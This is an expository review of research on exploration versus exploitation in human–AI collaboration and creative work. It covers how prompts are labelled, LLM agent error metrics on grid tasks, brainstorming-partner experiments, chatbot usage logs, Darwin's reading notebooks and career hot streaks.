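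*DiscoverLLM* (2026), a paper on training chatbots to help users discover what they want, uses a language model to label the chatbot's turns instead of the person's. A turn is divergent if it offers several options or asks questions, and convergent if it produces a single piece of work, such as a story. The analysis then uses every run of three consecutive turns. Half of a chatbot's turns are divergent both when it diverges three times and then converges three times, and when it alternates for six turns, but none of the runs alternate in the first case and all of them do in the second.

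In a creative writing task, the ordinary version of the model almost always converged several times in a row, revising the same story. The version that scored highest for discovery had the most balanced mixture of patterns. Only a few versions were compared, and they were trained in different ways, so the mixture may not be the reason for the higher score.

Studies of large chat logs use other units. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts the different purposes a person pursues in each quarter of their history with a chatbot. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, look for exploration in how people word their requests.

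### Labels from a language model

Holstein and colleagues propose using language models to label conversations, because coding many by hand is slow. They also hope to detect detrimental patterns during a conversation, so that the software could ask the person to explain their reasoning or consider another view. Both uses depend on accurate labels, but GPT-4o's labels for the market-analysis dialogue don't test accuracy, since the researchers wrote the dialogue to display the patterns and report no comparison with human coders.

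Random labelling errors make conversations look more balanced between exploration and exploitation than they were. If a model correctly labels 85% of exploratory prompts and 85% of exploitative ones, a person whose true exploration share is 10% will score 22% on average, and one whose true share is 90% will score 78%.

The share of segments is even more sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose someone types ten exploitation prompts in a row, and the model wrongly labels the fifth as exploration. Exploration rises from 0 to 10% of prompts but to 33% of segments, because the mistake splits one segment into three.

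A label that correctly describes what someone writes may also be a poor guide to what they do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a test of this with AI models that choose which experiments to run next. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. A language model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore, and the researchers compared the ratings with the experiments the models chose. For models that reasoned before choosing, the ratings did not correlate with how rare the choices were or how much they differed from earlier ones, and correlated only weakly and positively with how much new ground they covered. When the researchers gave the models a tool for estimating uncertainty, all three correlations were positive.

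People may differ from AI models in this respect. But someone who types "let's try something completely different" may then accept a small variation on the same plan, and an observer who labels only the prompts would miss that.

### A study that began with exploration

In *Structured human-LLM interaction design reveals exploration and exploitation dynamics in higher education* (2025), Flores Romero, Fung and colleagues avoided the labelling problem by building the categories into the task. The participants were 25 students, mostly doctoral, taking a course on AI in education at the University of Helsinki. Each used ChatGPT to create an imaginary scenario in which a school or university uses AI, and later planned a study and wrote an essay based on the scenario.

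Participants made their prompts by filling in templates with keywords. An exploration template opened a new chat and asked for a new scenario, while an exploitation template asked for more detail about a scenario already on the screen. The keywords came from cards based on the whole class's interests or from ChatGPT's answers. A researcher sat with each participant and entered the prompts.

The participants used 36 exploration prompts (47%) and 40 exploitation prompts (53%). The task produced much of what the researchers describe as a balance, because everyone had to begin by generating a scenario, which made 25 of the 36 exploration prompts compulsory. Of the 51 prompts that participants chose to add, 11 (22%) asked for another scenario and 40 (78%) developed an existing one.

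That preference may not mean they explored too little. Fifteen participants generated one scenario, nine generated two and one generated three. If the first scenario was good enough for a course assignment, they had little reason to ask for another. The study did not compare the scenarios people chose with those they might have found by looking further.

Participants rarely worked on a scenario before discarding it. Of the 11 they rejected, they had asked for more detail about only one. In foraging terms, they skipped poor patches after a glance instead of leaving good ones as the yield fell.

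The results also show that an exploration share can be a poor description of a short session. Six participants used no exploitation prompts, so their exploration share was 100%. One of them looked at a single scenario and stopped, which was the least exploration the task allowed, while the other five compared two or three scenarios before choosing. Another participant generated one scenario and asked five questions about it, for an exploration share of 17% by prompts. Counted by segments, that share is 50%, as it is for everyone who generated one scenario and then asked at least one question about it (14 of the 25 participants).

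Flores Romero and colleagues measured the range of topics in people's keywords and essays with the Shannon index,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each p is the share of the text that belongs to one topic. An essay entirely about one topic scores 0, and an essay divided equally among four topics scores 1.39.

The paper reports two main correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who used more exploration prompts had more diverse keywords (0.57). People who took more keywords from ChatGPT's answers wrote less diverse essays (−0.47).

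The link between exploration and diverse keywords is partly automatic, because every exploration prompt contained keywords from the cards and each new prompt was a chance to use more of them. Of the card keywords people used, 68% came from classmates' interests rather than their own. The cards may therefore have supplied some of the ideas that a person alone with a chatbot would have to find by exploring.

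The negative link between ChatGPT's keywords and essay diversity is more interesting, because people wrote the essays afterwards. Borrowing the chatbot's words may narrow people's thinking. But as Flores Romero and colleagues point out, people who already had a narrow focus may have found those words more useful. The number of exploitation prompts had no such link with essay diversity, so where people get their material may matter more than how often they exploit. A diverse essay isn't necessarily a good one, and the study did not compare exploration with the quality of the work.

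The sample was small and came from one course. Flores Romero and colleagues estimate that a study to confirm their findings would need at least 200 sessions. They had found links between prompting and computational thinking skills in the first year's data, but the links did not reappear after they added a second year. They also say their results "do not reflect typical use of ChatGPT", because people normally write their own prompts and can ask for another idea without opening a new chat.

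### What students ask and what they report

*What students ask matters* (Qu, Dai and Yin, 2026) analysed freer conversations, in which 106 first-year postgraduates at a Chinese university discussed either technology ethics or the relationship between science and philosophy with ChatGPT for a graded assignment. The researchers sorted the students' 1,538 questions into six types: factual, explanatory, application, analytical, evaluative and exploratory. An exploratory question is meant to generate a new idea or perspective, such as an alternative way to think about AI and human creativity. Two coders agreed on 76% of the questions in a sample, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.70.

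The researchers numbered the types from 1 for factual to 6 for exploratory and tracked the level through each conversation. Their fitted curves showed two typical paths. The average level for 57 students rose from 2.2 in the first round to 3.8 in the sixth, and was still 3.8 in the fifteenth. The other 49 students began at 3.8 and rose slowly to 4.7, with some exploratory questions near the end.

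Exploration in this sense came late, whereas Holstein and colleagues describe it as particularly valuable early in a task. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as exploration. The opening question in Holstein and colleagues' dialogue, about the difficulties businesses have with market data, would probably count as factual or explanatory under Qu and colleagues' scheme. People tend to explore early if exploration includes learning about an unfamiliar problem, but if only new ideas count, they may need to learn something first.

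Students whose scores kept rising reported more creative thinking than those whose scores levelled off (5.26 against 4.78 on a six-point scale) and slightly more critical thinking (5.26 against 4.93). Students who relied most on factual questions reported less of both. These ratings measure how students saw their own effort and don't show whether their ideas improved. Students who were already more interested in philosophy may have both asked deeper questions and felt more engaged, and all the students knew that a teacher would grade the conversation. The division into two paths is also approximate, because the model's estimated probability that a student belonged to the assigned group averaged only 82% to 83%.

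Researchers can also measure exploration with questionnaires, though these don't record what people did. Zeng, Kang and Chua (2026), in *Behavioral mechanisms and learning outcomes of University Students’ GAI-assisted learning*, surveyed 207 people at Chinese universities, mostly doctoral and master's students. The exploration items included trying different functions and experimenting with prompts, while the exploitation items covered using AI regularly for assignments and for improving academic writing. The study is therefore mainly about exploring and exploiting the tool rather than possible solutions to a problem, and someone could try every function of a chatbot while keeping to a single idea.

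Both scales were linked to how much people thought AI had helped them learn, but the link was stronger for exploitation (0.36) than for exploration (0.21). Some of the link with exploitation may come from similar wording. One exploitation item says that AI plays an important role in completing learning tasks, and one item about learning says that AI helps complete them more quickly. Someone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other.

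*How Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) reshapes students’ creativity in higher education* (Xu and Zeng, 2026), a survey of 424 students, found the opposite order. Exploration was slightly more strongly associated than exploitation with how creative students considered themselves (0.20 against 0.14). The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference in either study, and both studies asked everything in a single questionnaire, so they can't show what caused what. Together they are only weak evidence that exploitation helps people learn and exploration helps them create.

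The surveys are more useful for judging whether exploration and exploitation are opposites, as a single share implies. In both surveys, people who scored higher on one scale tended to score higher on the other, with a correlation of 0.15 for Zeng and colleagues and 0.58 for Xu and Zeng. Someone who uses AI every day can do a lot of both. The large gap between the correlations suggests that the questionnaires don't separate the two activities equally well.

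### Counting mistakes instead of shares

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another. They propose judging exploration by whether each move made sense given the information the agent had, which doesn't require choosing a correct share of exploration.

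The agent moves around a grid it can't see in full, one square at a time. Some squares contain tasks, and many tasks have prerequisites, as when a cook must find pasta and sauce before making pasta with sauce. The tasks have meaningless names such as B4KD, so the agent can't guess what goes with what. A task is ready when the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites. What the agent should do next depends on the situation:

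| What the agent knows | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| No task is ready | Explore |
| The final goal is ready | Exploit |
| Another task is ready, and there are no unseen squares left to visit | Exploit |
| Another task is ready, and there are unseen squares left to visit | Either |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful square. An agent surrounded by unseen squares could still wander back and forth forever, always getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also count moves that go round in circles. Since the agent last made progress, they add up

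S = c + e + n

where c is the number of loops it has closed, e is the number of times it has crossed between the same two squares beyond the second crossing, and n is the number of times it has been on the same square beyond the second visit. When there is more than one useful square to head for, a move that raises S is an error.

For example, suppose an agent walks along three squares in a row, from A through B to C and back to A. It has made no error, because looking down a dead end and returning is reasonable. If it then steps onto B again, it has crossed between A and B three times and visited B three times, so S rises from 0 to 2 and the step counts as an error.

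The researchers tested 13 language models. Those that made fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often. Exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. Much of this follows from the task, since an agent that never finds the necessary squares can't finish. The result doesn't show that exploration matters more than exploitation in general.

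Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the goal every time but explored to different degrees. They behaved similarly for the first half of the task. After that, Gemini continued to pass through unseen squares on its way to the goal, while Claude kept to squares it knew even when an unseen route was equally short. Since both models always succeeded, their results on this task give no reason to call one exploration share healthy and the other unhealthy.

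Park and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 different instructions, with 54 runs for each. It succeeded in 80% of runs when told to prioritise exploration, 72% when told to balance exploration and exploitation, 63% with no advice and 50% when told to prioritise exploitation. Asking for balance led to a lower success rate than asking for exploration, even though the balance instruction told the model to choose whatever balance would solve the task fastest. The difference is about four runs, however, and could be due to chance.

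A simple memory aid helped more. The researchers added a summary of the squares visited, the squares still to visit and the tasks that were ready. The model had already seen all this information, but GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and its exploration errors fell by more than four fifths. Its apparently poor exploration was largely due to poor record-keeping. The clinic manager might similarly ask a chatbot for ideas it has already suggested, because the earlier list has scrolled out of sight.

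A related method measures how much reward an agent loses through poor exploration and how much through poor exploitation. An exploration share can't show which loss is larger. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) compares an agent's reward with the best reward it could have earned from what it had discovered. Suppose the best possible result is worth 100, the best result available from the agent's discoveries is worth 70, and the agent earns 60. It lost 30 by failing to discover something better and 10 by failing to make the best use of what it had discovered.

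*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines how agents collect data to work out hidden rules. It distinguishes strategic exploration from random exploration, which changes several variables at once, and from collecting the same data again. Guidance increased the share of strategic exploration, but models with a higher share did not necessarily perform better. The paper suggests that some models repeated the same pattern of exploration without inferring the rules from the data.

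These methods work because the researchers know the whole map or the best possible reward. With an open-ended problem, nobody can list the unseen squares, and no agreed test shows that the goal is ready. Under Park and colleagues' rules, that leaves only two situations. A clinic manager with no promising idea should explore, and one with a promising idea may explore or exploit, so a wide range of exploration shares could be reasonable. An observer can still spot some clear mistakes, such as asking for the same list of ideas a third time or polishing a rota that the nurses have already refused to work.

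## Experiments that change how an AI partner contributes ideas

Scored dialogues can't show whether exploring leads to better ideas, because people who choose to explore may differ in other ways from people who don't. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help each person gets from an AI partner. But they control only the AI's part, and people can still explore or exploit as they like.

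### An AI that deepens or broadens

Komura and Yamada (2026), in *Deepening ideas vs. exploring new ones*, had 148 people in Japan brainstorm with GPT-4.1 about how a city café could increase its sales. The person and the AI took turns placing one idea at a time on a grid of 15 rows and 15 columns, for up to 20 ideas each. Each column was for one theme, so starting a new column counted as exploration and adding to an existing one counted as exploitation. The researchers assigned each person one of three partners:

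- The deepening AI looked from left to right for the first column with fewer than nine ideas, and added a related idea there. The limit of nine included the person's ideas.
- The broadening AI filled the top row from left to right, each time with an idea meant to be completely different from the rest. When the top row was full, it moved to the next row and developed the ideas at the top of each column.
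- The third AI chose between these two strategies at random.

Even the broadening AI did some exploiting. The top row had only 15 spaces, so at least 5 of the AI's 20 ideas built on existing ideas, and more did if the person had filled some of those spaces.

Afterwards, participants picked the ideas they would want to adopt and rated the AI. Competence trust combines ratings of how reliable and capable the AI seemed, and moral trust combines ratings of how ethical and sincere it seemed.

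| Average result | Deepening | Broadening | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | 4.79 | 4.04 | 4.16 |
| Moral trust | 4.82 | 4.26 | 4.21 |
| AI's ideas chosen | 6.98 | 5.22 | 6.20 |
| Person's own ideas chosen | 6.25 | 6.22 | 4.85 |
| People who found the AI's behaviour unclear | 8% | 28% | 24% |

People trusted the deepening AI more than the broadening one and chose about a third more of its ideas. The differences in how many of their own ideas they chose could be due to chance.

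Komura and Yamada suggest that people trusted the deepening AI because its behaviour was predictable. The broadening AI followed an equally strict rule, but fewer people could tell what it was doing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. A broadening AI that announced each change of direction might have been trusted as much.

Trust and adoption also don't measure originality or quality, and no expert judged either in this experiment. People tended to choose ideas that resembled others from the same session, and counting chosen ideas treats each variation as a separate success. If an AI helped the clinic manager with text reminders, the manager might adopt seven of its ideas about their timing and wording and still have only one plan, while five ideas from an AI that broadened the search could be five different plans.

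People also more often chose ideas from the upper left of the grid, even though the selection screen didn't show the grid. The AI started in that corner under both strategies, so many of these ideas were probably among the earliest, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of order. When Komura and Yamada analysed all 5,848 ideas together and adjusted for position and similarity, the AI's strategy made no significant difference to which ideas people chose. The strategy could still have affected whether people chose the AI's own ideas, because the analysis also included people's ideas, and adjusting for similarity removes any advantage that deepening gains by producing similar ideas. Still, the result makes the evidence on adoption weaker than the evidence on trust.

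The researchers recommend that an AI partner build on ideas people have started. Their deepening AI did this only loosely, because it worked on the leftmost column that still had room, regardless of who had started it or which idea the person liked best.

### An earlier comparison of breadth and depth

The limit of nine ideas per column came from an older experiment. In *CoQuest* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 20 researchers each used two versions of a system to develop research questions. The system was based on GPT-3.5, a model that is now outdated. Each click produced three questions. In the breadth-first version, all three followed from the same starting question. In the depth-first version, each question built on the one before, with no input from the person in between.

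After each task, participants rated the breadth-first version higher for trust (4.15 against 3.5 out of 5) and creativity (3.78 against 3.18). But when they rated individual questions during the task, they found the depth-first ones more novel (3.78 against 3.28) and more surprising.

Depth-first generation also involves some exploration, because a chain of small steps can drift to new topics. In one participant's chain about crowdsourcing and AI, medical diagnosis appeared in the second question and disappeared in the third. Some participants found such additions distracting, but more found them inspiring.

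People trusted the AI more when it offered breadth in CoQuest, but more when it deepened ideas in the café experiment. One explanation that fits both results is that people trust a partner they can follow. CoQuest users could easily compare three alternatives and choose one, but some couldn't see how the questions in a chain were connected. The depth-first version also made more decisions without the person and took longer to show all three questions, so the CoQuest experiment can't separate the effect of depth from those of control and waiting.

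Ratings of novelty generally rose as a line of questions got longer, then seemed to drop from the ninth question onwards, perhaps because the questions became repetitive. A person who always continues from the last question reaches the ninth in three clicks with the depth-first version and nine with the breadth-first one. In the café experiment, the nine ideas in a column shared a theme but didn't have to form a chain, so the limit of nine was a precaution rather than a known point where exploitation stops being useful.

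### Rewriting, suggesting and asking

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, studied how an AI should help, rather than whether it should explore or exploit. They asked 486 people in the UK for a creative new use for car features such as cameras and sensors. Some had no AI and some had an ordinary chatbot. The others wrote down a first idea and then got one of three kinds of help from GPT-4.1:

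- **Rewriting.** The AI rewrote the idea to make it more original and useful, and the person could edit the result.
- **Suggestions.** The AI suggested three alternatives, then three ways to develop the idea further.
- **Questions.** The AI used facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields to prompt alternatives. The person picked one, and the AI asked questions to help develop it.

With both suggestions and questions, people explored first and exploited afterwards, so comparing the two doesn't show which activity deserves more time.

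Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated each final idea for originality and usefulness, and averaging these ratings gave the measure of quality. The researchers measured diversity by how much the meaning of each idea's text differed from the average of the others in its group. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own (ownership) and how much mental effort the task took.

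| Kind of help | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only rewriting and questions clearly improved quality compared with no AI. Rewriting made people's ideas more alike, while questions made them more diverse than their first ideas. Suggestions took almost as much effort as questions but didn't significantly improve quality, and they made ideas slightly more alike.

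In a sample of 20 conversations with the rewriting AI, 90% of people accepted its version without developing it further. This would count as detrimental exploitation under Holstein and colleagues' framework, yet rewriting had the highest average quality, so passive use can apparently produce a good result on a single task. Holstein and colleagues are also concerned that people's abilities weaken over time, which would take a longer study to test.

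In a second experiment, 640 people each proposed a product for university students costing less than £40, and students rated the ideas. Maier and colleagues added a version of rewriting that took several steps and let the person make choices along the way. As before, questions and rewriting of either kind improved quality, but suggestions did not. But this time, suggestions led to much more diverse ideas than either kind of rewriting. Questions led to more diverse ideas than one-step rewriting, but not clearly more than rewriting in several steps.

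Across the two experiments, the results support the claim that questions improve quality while preserving diversity, but not the broader claim in the paper's summary that human-led help in general does so.

The ranking changed again when students said how likely they were to buy the products. Products developed with questions averaged 2.51 and those from several-step rewriting 2.50, compared with 2.34 for no AI and 2.24 for one-step rewriting. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that ideas can be rated highly for originality and usefulness without attracting buyers.

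High diversity isn't always a good sign either. Maier and colleagues suggest that ideas from the ordinary chatbot were diverse partly because some people didn't stick to the task. A single AI may also describe quite different ideas in similar words, which could make rewritten ideas look more alike than they are.

### When many people use the same AI

The clinic manager needs one good plan, and it doesn't matter if a hundred other clinics have the same one. It does matter to a health authority that hopes to learn from a hundred different trials. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how diversity changes as more people use the same AI. They define it as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random. If a fraction x of people use the AI, diversity is

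D(x) = (1 − x)²P + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

where P is the average difference between two pieces made without the AI, A is the average difference between two made with it, and M is the average difference between one of each.

Suppose P and M are 0.6 and A is 0.4. Diversity is then 0.598 when 10% of people use the AI, 0.55 when half do and 0.4 when everyone does. With these figures, the first users barely reduce diversity, so a health authority might not notice the drop until most clinics had the same assistant.

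Nguyen and colleagues estimated the quantities in this formula by collecting scientific hypotheses and very short stories that people wrote with and without an AI. As people use the AI more, average quality rises and diversity falls. Diversity falls fastest if people copy the AI's answer. It falls less if they draft the answer themselves or edit the AI's draft, and combining finer-grained interaction with a more varied AI reduces the loss further.

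*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found a similar trade-off in product ideas. AI-generated ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank among the best 10%, but they were more similar to one another. Someone who will use only one idea may still do best with the AI's list.

### Repeating the same instruction

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested what happens when a language model repeatedly gets the same kind of follow-up. No people took part. Four models each worked on 50 problems in each of three areas: scientific ideas, computer code and mathematics. The model received the problem in the first of 12 turns. In every later turn, it received only its previous answer and a fixed instruction. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", and others were specific.

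- **Mathematics.** Asking the model to elaborate on each step worked best, with 74% to 82% of answers correct by the last turn for three of the models. Asking for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20%.
- **Code.** The better models did best on the first turn. Claude Sonnet 4 began with 90% of its programs passing the tests in one condition, but success rates often collapsed to nearly zero by the fourth turn.
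- **Ideas.** Asking for novelty made ideas more original in the early turns but less feasible later. Asking for practicality made them clearer and more feasible.

In mathematics, elaborating on a solution (exploitation) appeared to work better than trying another method (exploration), but the experiment put exploration at a disadvantage. After the first turn, the model had the original problem only if its own answer repeated it. It could elaborate on a solution without the problem, but it needed the problem to find a new method. Missing requirements may also explain some of the failures in code. The mathematics result therefore doesn't contradict Schoenfeld's finding that students succeeded more often once they had learned to abandon approaches that weren't working.

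For generating ideas, Javaji and colleagues recommend widening the search first and narrowing it afterwards. This is sensible, but they didn't test it, since each run used the same instruction throughout. The four models are also old, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) tested a system that lets people switch between two modes, one for finding ideas from distant fields and one for refining an image. In an experiment with 24 people, posters made with this system were more novel and diverse than those made with ChatGPT. Because the system offered both modes together, the comparison can't show how much time people should spend in each.

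### How the best balance depends on the outcome

In research on designers, the answer can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) summarises decades of experiments and other studies on whether designers should look for inspiration close to the problem or far from it. One study found that distant sources make ideas more novel, while another found that near sources lead to better ideas, judged by which ones experts shortlisted. Others favour a moderate distance. The first two findings are compatible because a novel idea isn't necessarily a good one.

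The effect of an AI partner also depends on the user's expertise. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people wrote advertisements and the researchers counted clicks on social media. Non-experts who wrote their own text and asked an AI for feedback did better than non-experts without AI, and matched the experts. Experts who had an AI write the first draft did worse than experts working without one. *Harnessing Abundance* attributes this to the draft tying them to generic solutions.

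A clinic manager who wants staff to accept a plan next week therefore has some reason to ask an AI to develop ideas the staff already know. If the manager wants a plan that nobody at the clinic has thought of, distant sources or an AI that asks questions may be more useful. A health authority collecting proposals from many clinics has a reason to avoid one-step rewriting, even if it improves the average proposal.

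None of these experiments varied the share of exploration gradually, so they don't show what percentage is best. The random AI in the café experiment, which mixed deepening with broadening, was the closest to a balanced partner. It didn't rank first on trust or on the number of ideas people chose. But it switched regardless of what the person was doing, so a partner that switched at the right moments might do better.

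## Long-run records of chatbot users, scientists and firms

Someone can explore for a whole brainstorming session and still spend the rest of the year on one idea. Records covering months or decades can reveal this because they follow people and firms through their ordinary work. But nobody told them when to explore, so the records show what happened, and in what order, much better than they show why.

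### How chatbot users settle into habits

Zhu and colleagues analysed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took the opening prompts of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024, and separated the task in each prompt from the wording around it. In "Please write a notice about online booking", for example, the task is to write the notice, and the wording is "please".

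A program measured how similar the pieces of text were, and a piece counted as a new kind if it was different enough from everything the same user had written before. The researchers fitted two curves to the average counts for the 2,032 most regular users:

kinds of task ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

ways of asking ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

where i is the number of conversations so far. After 20 conversations, the average user had brought about 14 kinds of task but had only three or four ways of asking. By then, about 65% of further conversations introduced a new kind of task and 5% a new way of asking. They kept exploring what to ask for but had almost stopped exploring how to ask. The exact numbers depend on how different a text had to be to count as new, but the straight line for tasks and the flattening curve for wording appeared at every threshold the researchers tried.

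Different users settled on different wording, so they had probably not all discovered one best way to ask. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people have little reason to keep looking for better prompts, because almost any prompt gets a usable answer. Someone who receives a mediocre summary may assume the chatbot can't do better.

Users tended to keep their early wording. Among people who wrote "please" in their first five conversations, 29% of later conversations also contained it, compared with 2.5% among everyone else. The researchers interpret this as an effect of the early conversations. They tried to rule out the possibility that some people are simply polite by giving each user a personal baseline in their statistical model. But whether someone said "please" early on is a fixed fact about that person, so the model can't reliably separate a habit formed with the chatbot from one the person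 already had.

People whose early wording was more varied also kept using the chatbot for longer. The researchers measured variety as the average distance between a user's early prompts, with identical prompts at distance 0. Each extra 0.01 of distance went with 4.7% to 5.9% more days of use, depending on how many early conversations the analysis included. Varied wording may help people find more uses for a chatbot, or people who expect to use it a lot may experiment more at the start. The link could also arise because the records identify users by internet address, so a family sharing one connection would look like a single person with varied wording and a long history.

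Zhu and colleagues also examined 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their first prompts to GPT-4 differed more from their last prompts to GPT-3.5 than those last prompts did from one another. The researchers conclude that a new model can restart exploration. However, someone who switched from one fixed phrase to another, without trying any others, would produce the same result.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, tracked what 11,905 people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot for between April and September 2024. A language model assigned each conversation one of nine purposes, such as summarising or looking up a fact, and one of thirty subjects. The researchers divided each person's days of use into four equal periods and found that the number of different purposes and subjects fell by about 10% to 30% between the first period and the last. They describe this as a shift from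 exploration to exploitation.

A count like this can fall just because people talk to the chatbot less, even if their mix of purposes stays the same. Suppose someone picks one of four equally likely purposes at random for each conversation. They will have 3.6 different purposes on average in eight conversations but only 3.1 in five, a 15% fall that would look like less exploration.

Hicke and Tomlinson did not find the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on WildChat. Users active on up to 25 days took on more purposes and subjects over time, and the most active users showed no significant change. WildChat is an unusual sample because it attracts experienced users and includes many automated requests. Still, the two results together give little support to a general rule that people narrow their use of chatbots as they gain experience.

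Hicke and Tomlinson found that over the six months, simple fact-finding fell from 62% to 49% of all Copilot conversations, while requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. Most of the shift came from new users who arrived with different habits, and individuals changed very little. A health authority that compared its clinics' chats in April and September could mistake a similar change in who was using the chatbot for people learning to use it for harder tasks.

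Both studies measure variety across conversations, but people solving an open-ended problem often search within one conversation or across several on the same subject. If the clinic manager opens every chat with the same phrase and uses the chatbot only for planning, both studies would find almost no exploration, even if the manager considered twenty ways to shorten the queue. The records in both studies also date from 2023–24, and people may use today's far more capable models differently.

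### Darwin's reading

Charles Darwin kept a list of the books he read from 1837 to 1860, the period that led up to *On the Origin of Species*. Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2015), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks*, found the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction books on the list. They used a computer model to represent each book as a mixture of 80 topics, based on which words tend to occur together.

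The researchers measured how surprising each book was, given what Darwin had read before. If p is the earlier mixture of topics and q is the mixture in the new book, the surprise is

D = q₁ log₂(q₁/p₁) + q₂ log₂(q₂/p₂) + …

with one term for each topic. The result is in bits, and it is 0 when the two mixtures are identical. Suppose there are only two topics, and Darwin has just finished a book that is 90% geology and 10% travel. A book that is 80% geology and 20% travel then has a surprise of 0.06 bits, while one that is 10% geology and 90% travel has a surprise of 2.54 bits.

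Murdock and colleagues compared each book Darwin read with the one before it and with the average of everything he had read so far. The two comparisons can give different results. If a reader keeps alternating between geology and travel, both familiar subjects, each book differs greatly from the last, at 2.54 bits. But it differs by only 0.53 bits from the average of past reading, which is about half geology and half travel. If a reader has just taken up a new subject and reads ten books on it, those books will differ little from one another but a lot from the reader's past reading.

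To judge whether Darwin's surprise was high or low, the researchers shuffled his list 1,000 times, never placing a book before its publication date. His average surprise from one book to the next was 10.78 bits, compared with 11.41 for the shuffled lists, so he tended to read similar books one after another. If he had started with the same book and always chosen the most similar one remaining, the average would have been only 2.11 bits.

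The table shows Darwin's surprise relative to the shuffled lists in three periods of his working life. Negative numbers indicate exploitation and positive numbers exploration.

| Period | Compared with the previous book (bits) | Compared with all earlier books (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing up the *Beagle* voyage, 1837–1846 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| Studying barnacles, 1846–1854 | −0.96 | −0.06 |
| Preparing the *Origin*, 1854–1860 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

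The researchers took these periods from Darwin's biography, but a statistical model using only the surprise scores produced similar boundaries. One was 16 September 1854, a week after Darwin began sorting his notes on species. This is fairly good evidence that his reading changed around that time.

Darwin's reading became more exploratory over the years, whereas standard models predict that someone with limited time to use what they learn will explore less as time passes. According to Murdock and colleagues, Darwin may have done his early exploring before the record begins, including on the *Beagle*, or he may have needed to master some fields before he could explore others reliably.

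A third explanation is that Darwin's reading was exploratory at the level of subjects but not at the level of ideas. He had written essays on his theory in 1842 and 1844. When he read widely after 1854, he may have been looking for evidence and examples to support that theory, just as the clinic manager might read about hotels, airlines and hairdressers to improve a plan for online booking. A topic model can't distinguish this from a search for a different theory.

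This record also covers only Darwin, who was chosen because he succeeded. Without the notebooks of naturalists who read just as widely and discovered nothing, it can't show that his reading pattern helped him.

### Hot streaks in art, film and science

In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which a person's work has much more impact than usual. They measured impact by auction prices for art, IMDB ratings for films, and citations within ten years for scientific papers.

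Computer models sorted each artist's and director's works into styles, and each scientist's papers into topics. The researchers then calculated the Shannon index for the works in a given period and divided it by ln n, where n is the number of works. The result is 0 if all the works share one style or topic and 1 if each has a different one. For example, a scientist with five papers on one topic and one on another scores 0.25, while a scientist with two papers on each of three topics scores 0.61.

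The painter Jackson Pollock scored 0.59 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he made his famous drip paintings. The chemist John Fenn's score fell from 0.55 to 0.25 when he turned to the work that later won him a Nobel Prize. The researchers compared each career's actual hot streak with one assigned a random start time. Across all three professions, people's work was more varied than this baseline just before a hot streak and more focused once it began.

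They also tested whether exploration or exploitation alone was enough for a hot streak to begin. They called a period exploration if the person's work was more varied than that person's average, and exploitation if it was less varied. A hot streak was more likely than the baseline to begin when exploration gave way to exploitation, by 20.5% for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. It was less likely than the baseline to begin when exploration was not followed by exploitation, or when exploitation was not preceded by exploration.

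Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these increases are modest. If a hot streak had a 10% chance of beginning at a given point, a 20% increase would raise that chance to only 12%. The method also can't show how much exploration is best, because it compares people with their own average. A painter who usually sticks to one style counts as exploring after trying a second, while a painter who usually works in five may need to try a sixth.

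The obvious interpretation is that people explore, find something good and then develop it, but success could also cause the focus. A painter whose new style sells at high prices has a good reason to paint more of it, and a scientist with a widely cited paper can more easily get a grant to continue. The works within a streak may also not result from separate decisions. The director Peter Jackson's hot streak included all three *Lord of the Rings* films, so one decision to adapt a long novel accounts for much of the focus. The records cover only people with long careers, which leaves out anyone who explored, found nothing and gave up.

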